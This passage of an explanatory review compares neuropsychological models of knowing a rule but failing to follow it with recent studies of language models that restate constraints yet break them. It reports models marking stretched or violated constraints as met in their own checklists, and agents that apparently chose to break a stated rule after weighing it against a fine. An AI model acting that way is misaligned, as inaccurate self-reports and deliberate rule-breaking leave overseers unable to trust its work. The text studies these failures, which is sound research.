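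These explanations are easy to produce partly because Norman and Shallice's 1980 model contains no quantities. It does not specify, for example, how strongly schemas inhibit each other. Cooper and Shallice later built a computer model of the competition among routine actions in *Contention Scheduling and the Control of Routine Activities*. *A neurally plausible schema-theoretic approach to modelling cognitive dysfunction and neurophysiological markers* describes a schema model that sorts cards with few errors, so competition between schemas is at least a workable mechanism. The supervisory system is harder to define, because the main description of it is a list of things that habits cannot do. Attributing a patient's failure to it can therefore amount to saying that the patient failed at one of those things.

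### A rule that is stored but weakly linked

Daniel Kimberg and Martha Farah modeled the effects of frontal lobe damage without a supervisory system. In *A Unified Account of Cognitive Impairments Following Frontal Lobe Damage* (1993), they simulated four kinds of task that frontal patients often do badly, including card sorting. Their 1992 conference paper, *A Production System Model of Cognitive Impairments Following Frontal Lobe Damage*, describes how the model works and gives the error counts.

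The program contains productions, which are instructions of the form "if these conditions hold, do this". Its working memory holds the current goal, the features of the card or word in front of it, and relevant stored facts. Several productions usually fit the contents of working memory, and the program carries out the most active one. A production's activation is the sum of four amounts:

- a baseline, which is higher for actions that are often useful
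- priming, which remains for a few cycles after the program has carried out the production
- random noise
- support from working memory, which depends on how strongly the items that the production refers to are linked to each other

To simulate frontal damage, Kimberg and Farah weakened all the links between items in working memory by 50 or 80 per cent, without changing the items themselves.

In card sorting, the program keeps a record of which principles could still be correct. If it sorts by colour and receives feedback that this is wrong, it removes colour from the record, even when damaged. The link between shape and the remaining candidates then supports sorting by shape. Suppose that this support has a strength of 10 and that sorting by colour still has a strength of 4 because the last card primed it (the numbers are invented). The undamaged program sorts by shape. If damage weakens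 the link by 80 per cent, the support for shape falls to 2, and the program sorts by colour again. Its record is still correct but has too little influence to determine the response.

The table gives the number of errors in 1,000 trials of each task. The Stroop task uses colour words printed in a different colour, such as "blue" in red ink.

| Task | No damage | Links weakened by 50% | Links weakened by 80% |
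|---|---|---|---|
| Card sorting | 4 | 82 | 363 |
| Stroop, name the ink | 10 | 77 | 283 |
| Stroop, read the word | 0 | 2 | 80 |
| Sequence of movements | 0 | 77 | 531 |
| Recall where an item appeared | 2 | 81 | 379 |
| Recognize an item | 0 | 1 | 22 |

With the more severe damage, 282 of the 363 card-sorting errors were perseverative, meaning the program repeated the production from the previous trial. The damage impaired naming the ink color more than reading the word, as in patients, because reading has a higher baseline. Kimberg and Farah used the same noise and priming settings in every task, so the results did not come from tuning them to each task.

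The simulation is less informative about what patients know. Kimberg and Farah assumed that damage spares the goal because patients can often report it, and they did not test the program with questions about the rule. The simulation therefore shows that an intact rule is compatible with bad sorting, but not that damage leaves the rule intact. The two memory tasks suggest how the damaged program might handle questions about the rule. Recalling where an item appeared means choosing among five similar answers, and damage made this much harder. Recognizing the item only requires one answer to beat a default, and damage hardly affected it. The damaged program should therefore answer a question about the rule easily as long as few other answers compete with the correct one.

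Real patients rarely fail all four kinds of task. Kimberg and Farah suggest that this is because different frontal areas do the same job for different kinds of information. That is plausible, but it makes the theory hard to refute, since almost any mixture of spared and impaired tasks would fit it.

Kimberg and Farah's program also does not reproduce a detail of how people perseverate. *Parallel model-based and model-free reinforcement learning for card sorting performance* reports that young adults were less likely to perseverate when doing so meant repeating the exact response that had just been called incorrect. In the program, priming favours a sorting principle regardless of which pile the card goes to, so nothing in it discourages repeating the same pile.

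### An active rule and a latent habit

The third model comes from research on children. *Active versus latent representations* (Morton and Munakata, 2002) uses a neural network, a program made of many simple connected units, to explain why a child can know where trucks go and still put a blue truck with the blue star. The network has two kinds of memory. An active memory of the current rule lasts as long as certain units keep firing. A latent memory consists of changes that earlier sorting has left in the connections between units. Munakata had already used both in a model of infants who search for a toy in its previous hiding place.

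During the colour game, each correct sort strengthens the connections from "blue" to the box with the blue star. When the examiner announces the shape game, the child forms an active memory of the new rule, but the old connections stay as they are. Seeing a blue truck activates those connections, so the active memory has to overcome the habit. A simple question about trucks doesn't activate them. In this model, a young child fails because they can't keep the new rule active strongly enough, not because anything is damaged.

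An invented example shows how a rule can be strong enough to produce a response when nothing competes with it, but too weak to override a habit. The new rule has a strength of 0.4 and the old habit has a strength of 0.6. At each step, every possible response gains points equal to its strength, and the first to reach 2.8 wins. The actual network is more complicated than this race.

| What the child has to do | New rule | Old habit | Result |
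|---|---|---|---|
| Answer "Where do trucks go?" | 0.4, needs 7 steps | Not engaged | Correct after 7 steps |
| Sort a blue truck by shape | 0.4, needs 7 steps | 0.6, needs 5 steps | Wrong box |
| Answer "Where do blue trucks go in the shape game?" | 0.4, needs 7 steps | 0.6, needs 5 steps | Wrong box |

Another child, whose rule has a strength of 0.7, needs only four steps and sorts the blue truck correctly. Both children answer the simple question correctly, but she answers it three steps sooner.

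That difference in speed is the model's most distinctive prediction, and Blackwell and colleagues found it when they asked switchers and perseverators about stripes and dots. Answering time was also a better predictor of who would switch than age or general speed. The switchers' advantage did not depend on whether the answer changed from one question to the next, though it should have been largest when the answer changed if they were merely good at letting go of the previous one. Two of the three researchers had found the same link between speed and switching in an earlier experiment.

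This is fairly good evidence that rules vary in strength among children who can all state them, but the striped and dotted pictures stayed on the screen, so Buss and Spencer's objection about the boxes applies here too. A child could answer by looking for the stripes without using a rule, and switchers may just have been quicker to find them. Controlling for general speed does not exclude this possibility, because the speed tests involved drawing lines and lifting a finger from the screen, not finding a match.

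Related networks extend the idea from children to people with brain damage. In O'Reilly, Noelle and colleagues' (2002) network, the frontal cortex keeps information active, which biases a slower system of learned associations. This bias matters most when the sorting rule reverses and the old associations must be overridden. Rougier, Noelle and colleagues report in *Prefrontal cortex and flexible cognitive control* that a later network accurately simulated how both healthy people and patients with frontal damage perform on card sorting and the Stroop task.

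### Matched questions, reminders and practice

All three models explain the gap between knowing a rule and acting on it as competition between responses. Someone can still know a rule but fail to follow it because another response is stronger, so removing that response should help. Reordering the cards in the gambling task seems to have helped patients with ventromedial damage in this way.

The models differ more in what they predict when an examiner changes the question, gives a reminder or offers practice. Some of the predictions in the table are the modellers' own, and others follow from how the models work.

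| | Norman and Shallice | Kimberg and Farah | Morton and Munakata |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matched question | Wrong if the words trigger the habit, but speaking and acting can have separate schemas | Wrong more often, because more answers compete | Wrong, because the same habit competes |
| Reminder of the rule | Helps most if it comes as a signal to act | Helps little unless it narrows the options or strengthens a link | Helps while it keeps the rule active |
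| Practice with the new rule | Turns the right act into a habit that needs no supervision | Raises the baseline, which the damage does not affect | Builds a new habit in the connections |

When the questions were matched to the sorting task, three-year-olds answered as badly as they sorted. Morton and Munakata's model predicts this most directly. The Moscow woman's performance on the two-handed task favours Norman and Shallice's model, because she said mostly the right words while making mostly the wrong movements, which is easier to explain if speech and movement had separate schemas. Practising the words should also have made them more automatic. The other two models could explain her performance if they had separate pathways for speech and movement, but they would then no longer predict that matching the questions removes the difference between children's answers and their sorting.

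The evidence on reminders is mixed. Having children name the relevant feature before each sort helped many of them switch, as expected if naming strengthens the active rule. In the letter-monitoring task, however, reminders helped only about half of the people who had been ignoring the sign. Kirkham and colleagues note that feedback also helps three-year-olds sort better, but that many still use the old rule after hearing that it is incorrect. Kimberg and Farah's program similarly takes in feedback, but the feedback has too little effect on its next choice.

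Norman and Shallice's model could also explain why some frontal patients seemed to lapse more often after examiners told them the sorting principles. In their account, deliberately controlling a normally automatic action makes it slower and less responsive to the surroundings. The other two models don't obviously explain why telling patients the principles would do harm.

In all three models, practice with a rule should make it easier to follow, and practice with an old rule should make a new one harder to follow. But despite long training, the woman in Moscow went back to copying after a pause or a distracting conversation. A habit stored in connections should have survived these interruptions. Her correct taps may have depended on keeping the rule active, which a distraction could interrupt, but then it is odd that long training produced so little habit. Her failure to respond to the cross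 is also hard to explain with Morton and Munakata's model, because she had no movement to copy and even a weak rule should have been enough to produce a response.

### Findings that none of the models explains

Duncan's group found that people neglected a rule more often if they had also learned a rule for adding that they knew they would not need. In Norman and Shallice's model, an unneeded rule should not take up the supervisory system's capacity during the task. The other two models specify how established rules and habits compete, but not how people assemble rules from instructions. Duncan's task-model account covers that earlier stage, so it may be a necessary addition to these models rather than a rival.

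The models also explain little about the shopping errands. A person with no strong habit of overspending may still fail to economize because the thought never comes up. Norman and Shallice can attribute this to the supervisory system, but they do not explain how that system would bring an intention to mind at the right time. None of the models includes the emotional signals that somatic markers are supposed to provide, so they cannot explain why ventromedial patients in the gambling task lacked the skin response before choosing a bad deck.

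Teuber's card-sorting patients, who announced their errors as they made them, are the most difficult case for Norman and Shallice's model. Separate schemas for speaking and sorting would allow a patient to report an error while making it, but Norman and Shallice also assign both the monitoring and the biasing of actions to the supervisory system. A patient who notices his error but cannot correct it must have kept the monitoring and lost the biasing, and the model does not explain how damage could separate the two.

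## Language models that restate a rule and break it

A language model writes piece by piece, predicting each piece from the text available to it, called its context. Developers and users write rules into prompts, which normally stay in the context for the rest of the conversation. Saying that a model "remembers" a rule can therefore mean that the rule is still in the context, that the model can repeat it, or that the rule affects what the model writes next.

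In the letter-monitoring task, these would correspond to the slips of paper on the table, the correct answer when the experimenter asked for the rule, and the switch to the other side. But a model can repeat a rule by copying it from its context, so correct recall is weaker evidence of knowledge in a model than in a person who must answer from memory.

### Research proposals that drift from the brief

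In *Constraint Adherence Under Iterative Pressure in Multi-Turn LLM Ideation* (earlier titled *Models Recall What They Violate*), Kruthof (2026) tested whether models keep to fixed constraints while a user asks for improvements. Kruthof wrote 38 briefs for research projects, each with five to eight hard constraints and a few banned moves. One brief asked whether vaccine hesitancy in US counties predicted the severity of measles outbreaks. Its constraints excluded counties with fewer than 10,000 residents, and its banned moves included adding a simulation of how the disease spreads.

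Seven models worked on every brief. In the pressure condition, the user asked for a proposal, made four more requests, and then asked for a final version. The first of these requests was "Make it more novel and more publishable, but keep it feasible", and another was for an additional component. In a control condition, the user wrote only "Continue." instead of these requests. The models had standing instructions to refuse any change that would break a hard constraint and to end every answer with a checklist of the constraints.

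After each of the first five replies, Kruthof used a restatement probe, which asked the model to repeat word for word the objective, constraints and banned moves it had been given. Kruthof ran the probe in a copy of the conversation, so it could not affect the later proposals. In the letter-monitoring task, by contrast, some people began to follow the rule after the experimenter asked them to state it.

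Accuracy on the last probe averaged 97.3 per cent. Nearly all of the shortfall came from one model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, which scored 81.2 per cent. Kruthof had limited the length of the answers, and 166 of this model's 228 final answers had hit the limit. When Kruthof repeated the questions with a higher limit, the model's accuracy rose to 100 per cent.

To measure adherence, Kruthof had another language model score each final proposal from 0 to 4. A score of 4 meant the proposal fully respected every hard constraint, and a 3 meant it broke none but stretched one or handled it ambiguously. A run counted as "knows but violates" if the tested model got at least 80 per cent of the last probe right and its proposal scored below 4. Two models, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, separately judged all the proposals from the pressure condition.

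| Model | Knows but violates, Opus 4.6 as judge (%) | Knows but violates, GPT-5.4 as judge (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 7.9 | 42.1 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 15.8 | 68.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 25.0 | 80.3 |
| Qwen3-235B | 55.4 | 95.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 75.0 | 98.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 76.3 | 96.1 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 93.4 | 96.1 |

The cut-off answers had lowered Gemini 3.1 Pro's "knows but violates" rate from 25.0 to 18.4 per cent with Opus as judge, which made the model look better than it was. About 30 per cent of its runs under pressure failed the recall test because the answer was incomplete, so they could not count towards that rate.

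The judges' scores differed by only about half a point on average, but most proposals scored 3 or 4, so a slightly stricter judge moved many of them across the cutoff. GPT-5.4 had the lowest rate with either judge, including when it judged its own work. The judges disagreed on which model was worst. The paper's first version reported rates from 8 to 99 per cent and named Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the worst, but one judge had scored Sonnet and another had scored the other models. Kruthof has withdrawn that ranking.

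### How serious the violations were

After Kruthof corrected for the cut-off answers, every run in the pressure condition passed the recall test, so the "knows but violates" rate equals the share of proposals that scored below 4. Because of this ceiling effect, the test cannot show whether some models retained the rules better than others.

Many proposals also fell short without pressure. In the original scoring, 33 per cent scored below 4 when the model wrote only one reply, 31 per cent when the user only said "Continue.", and 53 per cent under pressure. Pressure clearly made adherence worse, but a model's rate in the table does not reflect pressure alone.

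Opus, as judge, gave a score of 3 to 91 per cent of the "knows but violates" runs, so the proposals usually stretched a constraint rather than broke it. Human raters were stricter and found at least one outright violation in two of 26 single-reply proposals and in 15 of 41 written under pressure. This may be partly because the raters did not see the model's closing checklist, which marked the constraints as met. The human ratings are the best evidence that models break rules they can repeat, though in a minority of runs.

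The measles brief shows how this can happen. In its first reply, before the user had applied any pressure, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite changed the minimum population from 10,000 to 1,000, and repeated the wrong number in every later checklist. The probes after the second and fourth replies also gave 1,000, but the probe after the fifth gave the correct figure. By then the conversation contained both the original rule and the model's incorrect copies. The model may have drawn on the copies when writing proposals and on the brief when told to reproduce it exactly. This would be closer to following a wrong version of the rule, as some of Bhandari and Duncan's participants did, than to ignoring the right one.

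### Checklists, reminders and warnings

The models' closing checklists rarely showed a problem. In the proposals of the five commercial models, a judge marked 282 constraints as stretched or violated. The models included 229 of these in their checklists, marking 223 as met and none as unmet. This resembles the woman in Moscow, who said her wrong taps were right, more than Teuber's patients, who announced their errors. However, some of the 282 may not have been real departures. When Opus rechecked 50 from the final text alone, it classified six as clear departures, 19 as not departures, and 25 as unclear.

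Kruthof had the models go back over the brief after the second and fourth replies, which should have helped if they had lost track of the rules. Qwen's rate fell from 55 to 36 per cent, but Llama's hardly changed, from 93 to 92 per cent. Sonnet's fell from 99 to 87 per cent with GPT-5.4 as judge. Among runs in which Sonnet's final answer had not hit a length limit, it fell much further, from 26 out of 26 to 11 out of 20.

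In a further test of four models, a separate model checked each reply and warned the tested model when it had clearly violated a constraint. Only Flash-Lite improved detectably, from 76 to 50 per cent. Reminders had similarly mixed results in the letter-monitoring task.

A model may also have broken the rule because it gave the user's latest request priority over the brief. Its standing instructions forbade this, so it would still be a violation, but one caused by conflicting instructions rather than neglect. The letter-monitoring task had no such conflict, since nobody asked people to ignore the plus sign, whereas here the user kept asking for additions. Kruthof accepts that this may be part of the effect. It is unlikely to be all of it, because the same requests produced very different rates in different models.

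Kruthof also cautions that the probe measures whether the model can retrieve the rules on request, not how much weight it gives them while writing. The probe shows that the rules were in the context and that the model could repeat them, but it cannot show whether they influenced a particular sentence of the proposal. The question is also easy, because the model only has to copy a rule, not apply it to the proposal.

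### Formatting rules with extra work

Other researchers have borrowed from work on prospective memory. Mittal (2026), in *Did You Forget What I Asked?*, gave three models writing tasks with a formatting rule, such as writing an essay entirely in capitals. The prompt also contained other work, such as a trivia question, up to five arithmetic problems or a news article to summarize. A program checked whether the response followed the rule.

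Without the extra work, the models followed the rule 86 to 89 per cent of the time. Mittal summarizes the drop under load as 2 to 21 per cent, while the main results table shows falls of 1.1 to 19.5 percentage points. Compliance fell most with five arithmetic problems, to between 67 and 72 per cent. However, DeepSeek-V3.1 complied more often with three problems than with one, so more work did not always mean more failures.

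Compliance rose to between 90 and 100 per cent when the prompt put the rule under a heading that called it important and ended with a reminder to follow it. The new prompt also left out the original writing task, so a model that had been writing an essay and solving a problem now only had to solve the problem. The rise therefore does not show that the models had only needed a cue. Compliance was usually higher than it had been with no added work at all, which suggests that the simpler prompt was part of the reason. A fair test would add the reminder and change nothing else.

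Compliance fell most for rules about the end of a response. Adding one arithmetic problem reduced DeepSeek's compliance with a required closing phrase by 50 percentage points but had little effect on compliance with rules against commas or certain words. Mittal suggests that a model can apply a prohibition continuously as it writes but has to recall a closing phrase at the end of a long answer.

Ambiguous wording in the prompt may be a simpler explanation. Someone told to write an essay ending with a certain phrase, and then to solve a problem, could reasonably put the phrase at the end of the essay. A program that looks for it at the end of the whole response would count that as a failure. With only six prompts for each type of rule, a few such cases would noticeably lower the score.

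The extra load sometimes hurt the other task too. The model o4-mini solved 93 per cent of single arithmetic problems without a formatting rule and 86 per cent with one. Its accuracy fell to 27 per cent with three problems and a rule. There was no test of three problems without a rule, so it isn't clear how much of the fall the rule caused.

Mittal described the failures as forgetting but scored only whether the models followed the rule and did the other task correctly. A model that broke the rule might still have been able to repeat it.

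### A simulated week of errands

*PM-Bench* (Liu and Gabriel, 2026) tests prospective memory over a longer period. It adapts Virtual Week, a board game psychologists use to test whether people remember to do things. This version has 80 steps over seven days. At each step, a language-model agent reads a short scene, chooses an everyday activity such as pouring coffee, and decides whether anything it was meant to do is now due.

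The agent chooses from a menu that mixes real tasks with distractors. The menu might list "Finish the intake form" but leave out that the agent should do this only once a form appears in the appointment portal. The agent therefore has to know when to act, but doesn't have to recall the action. For some tasks, it also has to check a clock, an email account or another source that stays hidden until the agent asks for it.

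Liu and Gabriel separate several kinds of error. An agent that does the right task one step late has kept the intention but mistimed it. One that keeps to an appointment's old time has missed an update. Their main score, F1, penalizes both missed tasks and unnecessary actions:

F1 = 2 × correct actions / (2 × correct actions + wrong actions + missed actions)

If three tasks are due and the agent does two of them and nothing else, it scores 80 per cent. An agent cannot score well by selecting everything on the menu.

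Eight models averaged 60.0 per cent in the basic set-up. Letting the models keep a written list of up to five pending tasks raised the average to 62.8 per cent, and letting them switch on periodic reminders to check for information raised it to 65.1 per cent. The paper's abstract gives 65.1 per cent as GPT-5.4's score, but in the results table it is the average of all eight models. GPT-5.4 scored 79.1 per cent with the same set-up.

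With the optional nudges, agents completed 55 per cent of the tasks that required checking the clock but only 10 per cent of those that required checking another hidden source. In one run, a task became due when an update about a library hold arrived, but GPT-5.4 never checked for the update. The failure resembles those of Shallice and Burgess's patients, who had no external cues and had to remind themselves to act. A set-up in which several models worked together made 1,661 checks across the eight runs, compared with 106 in the basic set-up, but still averaged only 45.2 per cent.

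The menu helps to separate what to do from when to do it, but an agent that misses a task may either have no longer been able to state the condition for acting, or have been able to state it and failed to look for it. The scoring covers only what agents do, so it cannot distinguish these two failures. The written lists could help, since a task that an agent listed correctly and then missed would be a better candidate for a knowledge-action dissociation. Liu and Gabriel did not test people on this version, so there is no human score for comparison.

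### Do prohibitions fade in long conversations?

Mittal's tests used single responses. In *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents*, Gamage (2026) studied conversations of up to 25 turns and found that models broke prohibitions more often as the conversation went on but kept following positive requirements. The models helped investigate a fault in a web application. On the second turn, they read a policy file with eight formatting rules, three requirements and five prohibitions. After many turns of routine work, the user asked for a detailed summary of the incident, and a program checked the summary against the rules.

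Mistral Large 3 obeyed the rule against bullet points in 73 per cent of trials at turn 5, 33 per cent at turn 16 and 20 per cent at turn 25, but it included a required incident number every time. The study covered 12 models, but only four have results for individual rules over time. The table gives their compliance at turns 5 and 25, and each figure is based on 30 trials.

| Model | No bullet points (%) | No code blocks (%) | Include the incident number (%) | End with a set tag (%) |
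|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 3 | 73 → 20 | 100 → 53 | 100 → 100 | 100 → 100 |
| Qwen 3.5 | 60 → 10 | 100 → 93 | 100 → 100 | 47 → 33 |
| Nemotron 120B | 77 → 63 | 100 → 100 | 37 → 100 | 43 → 87 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 100 → 100 | 100 → 100 | 100 → 100 | 100 → 100 |

The claim about prohibitions in general depends heavily on the bullet-point rule, because the other three prohibitions, on headers, the first person and the word "however", still had at least 87 per cent compliance at turn 25 in all four models. Qwen also broke a positive requirement more than half the time. The bullet-point rule was itself partly a requirement, because the policy told models to use numbered lists instead.

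Other results also count against a simple division between prohibitions and requirements. Mittal found that prohibitions held up best, and in Kruthof's study models broke them less than any other type of constraint, at 2.5 per cent of checks. Both studies used much shorter conversations, so prohibitions might still fade in longer ones. But the strength of the competing habit may matter more than whether a rule requires or forbids something. For example, models often use bullet points in technical summaries, so a ban on them may be harder to follow than a ban on the word "however".

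A model may also copy its own earlier replies, since each incident number or forbidden bullet point in the conversation gives it another example. Gamage favours a different explanation, that the model attends less to the policy as text accumulates, but acknowledges that the experiment cannot distinguish between the two. One could test this by replacing the earlier replies with ones that follow every rule and seeing whether compliance recovers.

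Another part of the experiment resembles Duncan's unneeded rule about adding. Gamage added descriptions of 20 cloud-computing tools that had nothing to do with the fault. In two other models, the share of summaries that broke at least one rule rose, by 13 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 7 for Llama 3.3 70B. Descriptions of about the same length without the cloud-computing content did less harm, so the amount of text was not the only cause. Gamage recommends repeating the prohibitions every few turns, which is sensible, but none of the experimental conditions tested it.

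The study used the term "Security-Recall Divergence" but never tested recall of the rules. After the summary, the user asked how many seconds had passed between two events in the log. This question checked that the model could still reason about the incident, but answering it correctly did not require recalling the policy.

A decline over time has also appeared in ordinary use. *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (2026) examined an agent that people talked to during a randomized trial. Its prompt limited replies to two sentences. Early in a session, 82 per cent of replies kept to the limit, compared with 62 per cent after the fifteenth turn. The agent followed only rules that could be checked from the output, and none of the rules about how to behave. This is useful evidence from outside a scripted test, but it comes from one model with two prompts.

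### Comparison with goal neglect

None of the four experiments establishes all three features of goal neglect.

| Experiment | Gross failure | Correct recall | Link with low general ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research briefs | In some runs, though most faults were stretched constraints | Yes, tested after each of the first five replies | Not tested |
| Formatting with extra work | Not overall, since average compliance stayed above 66 per cent | Not tested | Not tested |
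| Simulated week | Yes, for tasks with hidden cues | Not tested | Not tested |
| Long debugging session | Yes, mainly for bullet points in two models | Not tested | Not tested |

The gap between knowing a rule and following it may be linked to a model's ability. GPT-5.4 had a lower "knows but violates" rate than GPT-5.4-mini, and Gemini 3.1 Pro had a lower rate than Flash-Lite. In the basic version of the simulated week, Qwen models of increasing size scored 42, 43 and 51 per cent. But size is not the same as fluid intelligence. A proper test would need many more models and a separate measure of how well they solve unfamiliar problems.

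The failures also differ in timing. People doing the letter-monitoring task mostly neglected the rule at the start, whereas Mistral followed the bullet-point rule most of the time at first and broke it more often later. Mistral's pattern looks more like losing track of an instruction than failing to put it into effect.

It was unclear whether people who showed goal neglect had thought of the rule during the task. Some language models write out their reasoning before they answer, which gives researchers better evidence of whether they considered it. In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (2026), agents had to recommend a vendor under a stated rule, and the researchers varied the fine for breaking it. When agents broke the rule, they mentioned it in their reasoning about 96 per cent of the time, according to the language models that classified the responses. Those agents had not overlooked the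 rule, so "neglect" is the wrong word for what they did. They may have weighed the rule against the fine and decided to break it.

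## Language-model agents that judge a situation correctly and choose badly

An agent can also choose badly when it has been given no rule. Many agents have to work out for themselves what is happening and what to do. Such an agent may act wrongly because it misjudged the situation, or it may judge the situation correctly and still make the wrong choice. Researchers often call the second case a "knowing-doing gap", but they use this and similar terms for three different failures.

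A model may describe a procedure correctly but fail to carry it out. *Comprehension Without Competence* (Zhang, 2025) reports that Claude Sonnet 4 said 9.11 was larger than 9.9. Yet the model could explain how to line up the decimal points and compare the digits, and it compared the same two numbers correctly when it used them as an example in its explanation.

*STOCKTAKE* (2026) describes language-model agents that run a simulated business. They state the correct diagnosis in their reasoning, such as a shift in demand, but then do the wrong thing. A model may also name the best option and pick another, as when it works out that it should press the blue button and then presses the red one.

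The clearest evidence of a gap between knowing and acting comes from models that name the best option and then choose another, because they have nothing left to work out. By contrast, a model that can explain how to compare decimals still has to compare them, and a model that has noticed a shift in demand still has to decide how much to order.

### Calculating the best button and pressing another

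In a multi-armed bandit, a game that resembles the Iowa Gambling Task, each option pays out at random around its own average, and the player has to find the best option by trying them. *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025) tested three sizes of Google's Gemma 2 model on these games. In one version, the prompt listed some coloured buttons and the model's past choices and rewards, and the model wrote brief reasoning before naming a button.

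A player who always presses the button that has paid best so far may never discover a better one. A standard method called the upper confidence bound avoids this by adding a bonus for buttons that the player has rarely tried. In its common form, the value of a button is

average reward so far + √(2 ln t / n)

where t is the total number of presses and n is the number of times the player has pressed that button. Suppose that after 20 presses, red has averaged 0.6 over ten presses and blue paid 0.4 on its only press. Red's value is about 1.37 and blue's is about 2.85, so the player should press blue. A greedy player presses red.

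Schmied and colleagues had the largest model write out this method, calculate the values and act on them. Its reasoning was correct 87 per cent of the time. Even when the reasoning was correct, 64 per cent of the model's actions were greedy, meaning it chose the best of the buttons it had already tried. The calculation and the choice concerned the same buttons and appeared in the same answer, so the gap between them can't be explained by knowledge being tested with an easier question. In this respect the model resembles Teuber's patients, who said a card was wrong as they put it down.

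The smallest model failed differently. When the researchers gave it histories in which one action appeared up to 100 times, it chose the most frequent action 96 per cent of the time, regardless of the reward, compared with 14 per cent for the largest model. The smallest model's behaviour looks like perseveration, but it had not made the earlier choices itself, so it may just have been copying text from its prompt.

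These figures describe small models from 2024. Schmied and colleagues found that training the Gemma models on rewards from the games made them explore more and narrowed the gap between their judgments and their choices. *PaperGuide* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar failure in small models that answer questions about scientific papers. A model may correctly work out that the answer is probably in a different section, yet keep repeating the same search.

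*The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* (2026) suggests another reason why a model might fail to act on what it knows. The best policy sometimes requires choosing at random with specific probabilities, which language models do badly. That could explain failures in games where a predictable player loses. It doesn't explain the greedy choices in the bandit test, because choosing the button with the highest upper confidence bound requires no randomness.

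### What an agent believes about a grid

Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, studied how an agent goes from judging to acting in a text game. The agent, gpt-oss-20b, has to collect a key, pass through a locked door and reach a goal on a nine-by-nine grid. At each step it sees the whole map and whether it has the key, reasons in writing, and moves left, right, up or down. It has nothing to remember, so forgetting cannot explain a bad move.

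The researchers estimated the agent's beliefs, meaning its information about the current state of the game, in two ways. They asked it questions in a separate run, such as whether the square above it was a wall. They also trained small programs called probes on its activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text, to predict the agent's position, whether it had the key, and whether the door was open.

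They also needed to know which positions the agent preferred, so they used inverse reinforcement learning, which infers preferences from choices. Here it gave each position a value so that moves towards higher values matched the agent's actual moves as closely as possible. The belief-action gap is the expected value of the best move, given the decoded belief, minus the expected value of the move the agent made.

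In an invented example, the decoded belief gives a 70 per cent chance that the agent is at A and a 30 per cent chance that it is at B. Moving up is worth 2 from A and 0 from B, and moving right is worth 0 from A and 1 from B. The expected values are 1.4 for up and 0.3 for right, so an agent that moves right has a gap of 1.1. The gap doesn't count the agent's uncertainty about its square as an error, because both expected values use the same belief.

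Over 3,194 decisions, the gap averaged 0.467 when the agent had to move at once and 0.268 when it could reason first. However, the decoded beliefs were less accurate after reasoning. On positions excluded from the probes' training data, the probes identified the agent's exact square 34.8 per cent of the time before reasoning and 13.1 per cent after it. If the probes reflect the agent's beliefs reliably, reasoning did not narrow the gap by giving the agent a clearer idea of where it was.

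The estimated values are the weakest part of this argument. They predicted only 29.2 per cent of the immediate moves and 45.2 per cent of the moves after reasoning, while random guessing among four moves would get 25 per cent right. The researchers also fitted the values to the agent's own moves, separately before and after reasoning. A better fit makes the moves look more consistent with the agent's preferences, so the better fit after reasoning may explain part of the fall in the gap.

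Direct questions provide evidence that doesn't depend on such estimates. In three cases where the agent walked into a wall, it correctly answered, when asked, that the way was blocked. These cases are a small, selected sample, and answering a question about one direction is easier than choosing among four moves. Still, each answer contained the one fact the agent needed to avoid the wall.

Changes in the agent's preferred move also rarely coincided with changes in how accurately it read the map. The researchers repeatedly interrupted its reasoning to make it choose a move, and at various points they asked it six questions about the current state. Its preferred move changed six times on average before it settled, typically about halfway through its reasoning. In only 14 of 682 changes of preference did any of the six answers switch between right and wrong.

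### Why decoded information may go unused

A probe can find information in a model's activations that the model doesn't use to make its choice. For example, a probe may be able to detect an agent's position even if that information doesn't affect the agent's move.

The probe may also compute part of the answer itself, rather than only reading it from the activations. In a related experiment, Okcu and colleagues trained a program to predict the agent's own moves from its activations, and it was right 45.4 per cent of the time. When they trained it on the best moves instead, it was right 96.0 per cent of the time. The activations may already have distinguished good moves from bad ones, but the program could also have detected roughly where the agent was and learned during training which way to go from there.

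A stronger test is to change the information and see whether the action changes. Okcu and colleagues pushed the agent's activations in a direction associated with a particular move, and the agent chose that move 3.6 per cent of the time, no more often than after a push in a random direction. Adding a sentence to the written reasoning that said the agent's second choice was correct worked far better, switching its preference in 62.5 to 100 per cent of cases, depending on how settled the preference was. The researchers caution that other changes to the activations might have worked. *Represented but Not Used* (2026) did find directions in agents' activations that influenced their preferences, and also found that the value of each action could be decoded even when the agent chose a worse one.

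Researchers can partly avoid the problem by using the model's stated beliefs. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) compares what a model earned in a game with what it could have earned by responding as well as possible to its own belief, and reports a gap for both stated and decoded beliefs. The gap measures how much the model lost by not acting on its belief, but doesn't explain why it failed to do so. *STOCKTAKE* points out that the ideal player in such a comparison must have the same information as the agent. If the ideal player can see things hidden from the agent, the difference between their scores includes what the agent lost because it lacked that information.

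### Several kinds of wrong choice

Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026), in *Reading Right, Acting Wrong*, tested 17 fast systems that pick an action from a list without writing any reasoning, and one reasoning model, GPT-6.1 Sol. For situations drawn from simulated household, customer service and other tasks, they asked each system what to do next and, separately, several factual questions, such as whether the last action had succeeded. When the six most accurate systems chose a wrong action, they had answered every factual question about the situation correctly in 73 to 85 per cent of cases.

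That figure makes misreading look less important than it is. These six systems answered all the factual questions correctly in 83 to 94 per cent of situations, so most errors of any kind would fall in those situations. JEV, a commercial system from TypeSafe AI, chose wrongly in 21 per cent of the situations where it had every fact right and in 38 per cent of the others. When the researchers calculated the consequences exactly in three simulators, they also found that 5 to 42 per cent of the "wrong" actions were as good as the official answer, depending on the system and the simulator.

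When a model answers questions about the facts correctly but acts wrongly, this suggests a failure of choice only if those facts determine the right action. The researchers therefore built 1,200 situations in which they did. Each situation included four ordered rules, an instruction to apply the first rule whose condition held, and a history that established four relevant facts and four irrelevant ones. When asked about the relevant facts, JEV almost always answered correctly. It chose the right action every time when given a list of the facts without the history, but only 79.1 per cent of the time when given the history alone.

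Several changes to the prompts helped to show what had gone wrong.

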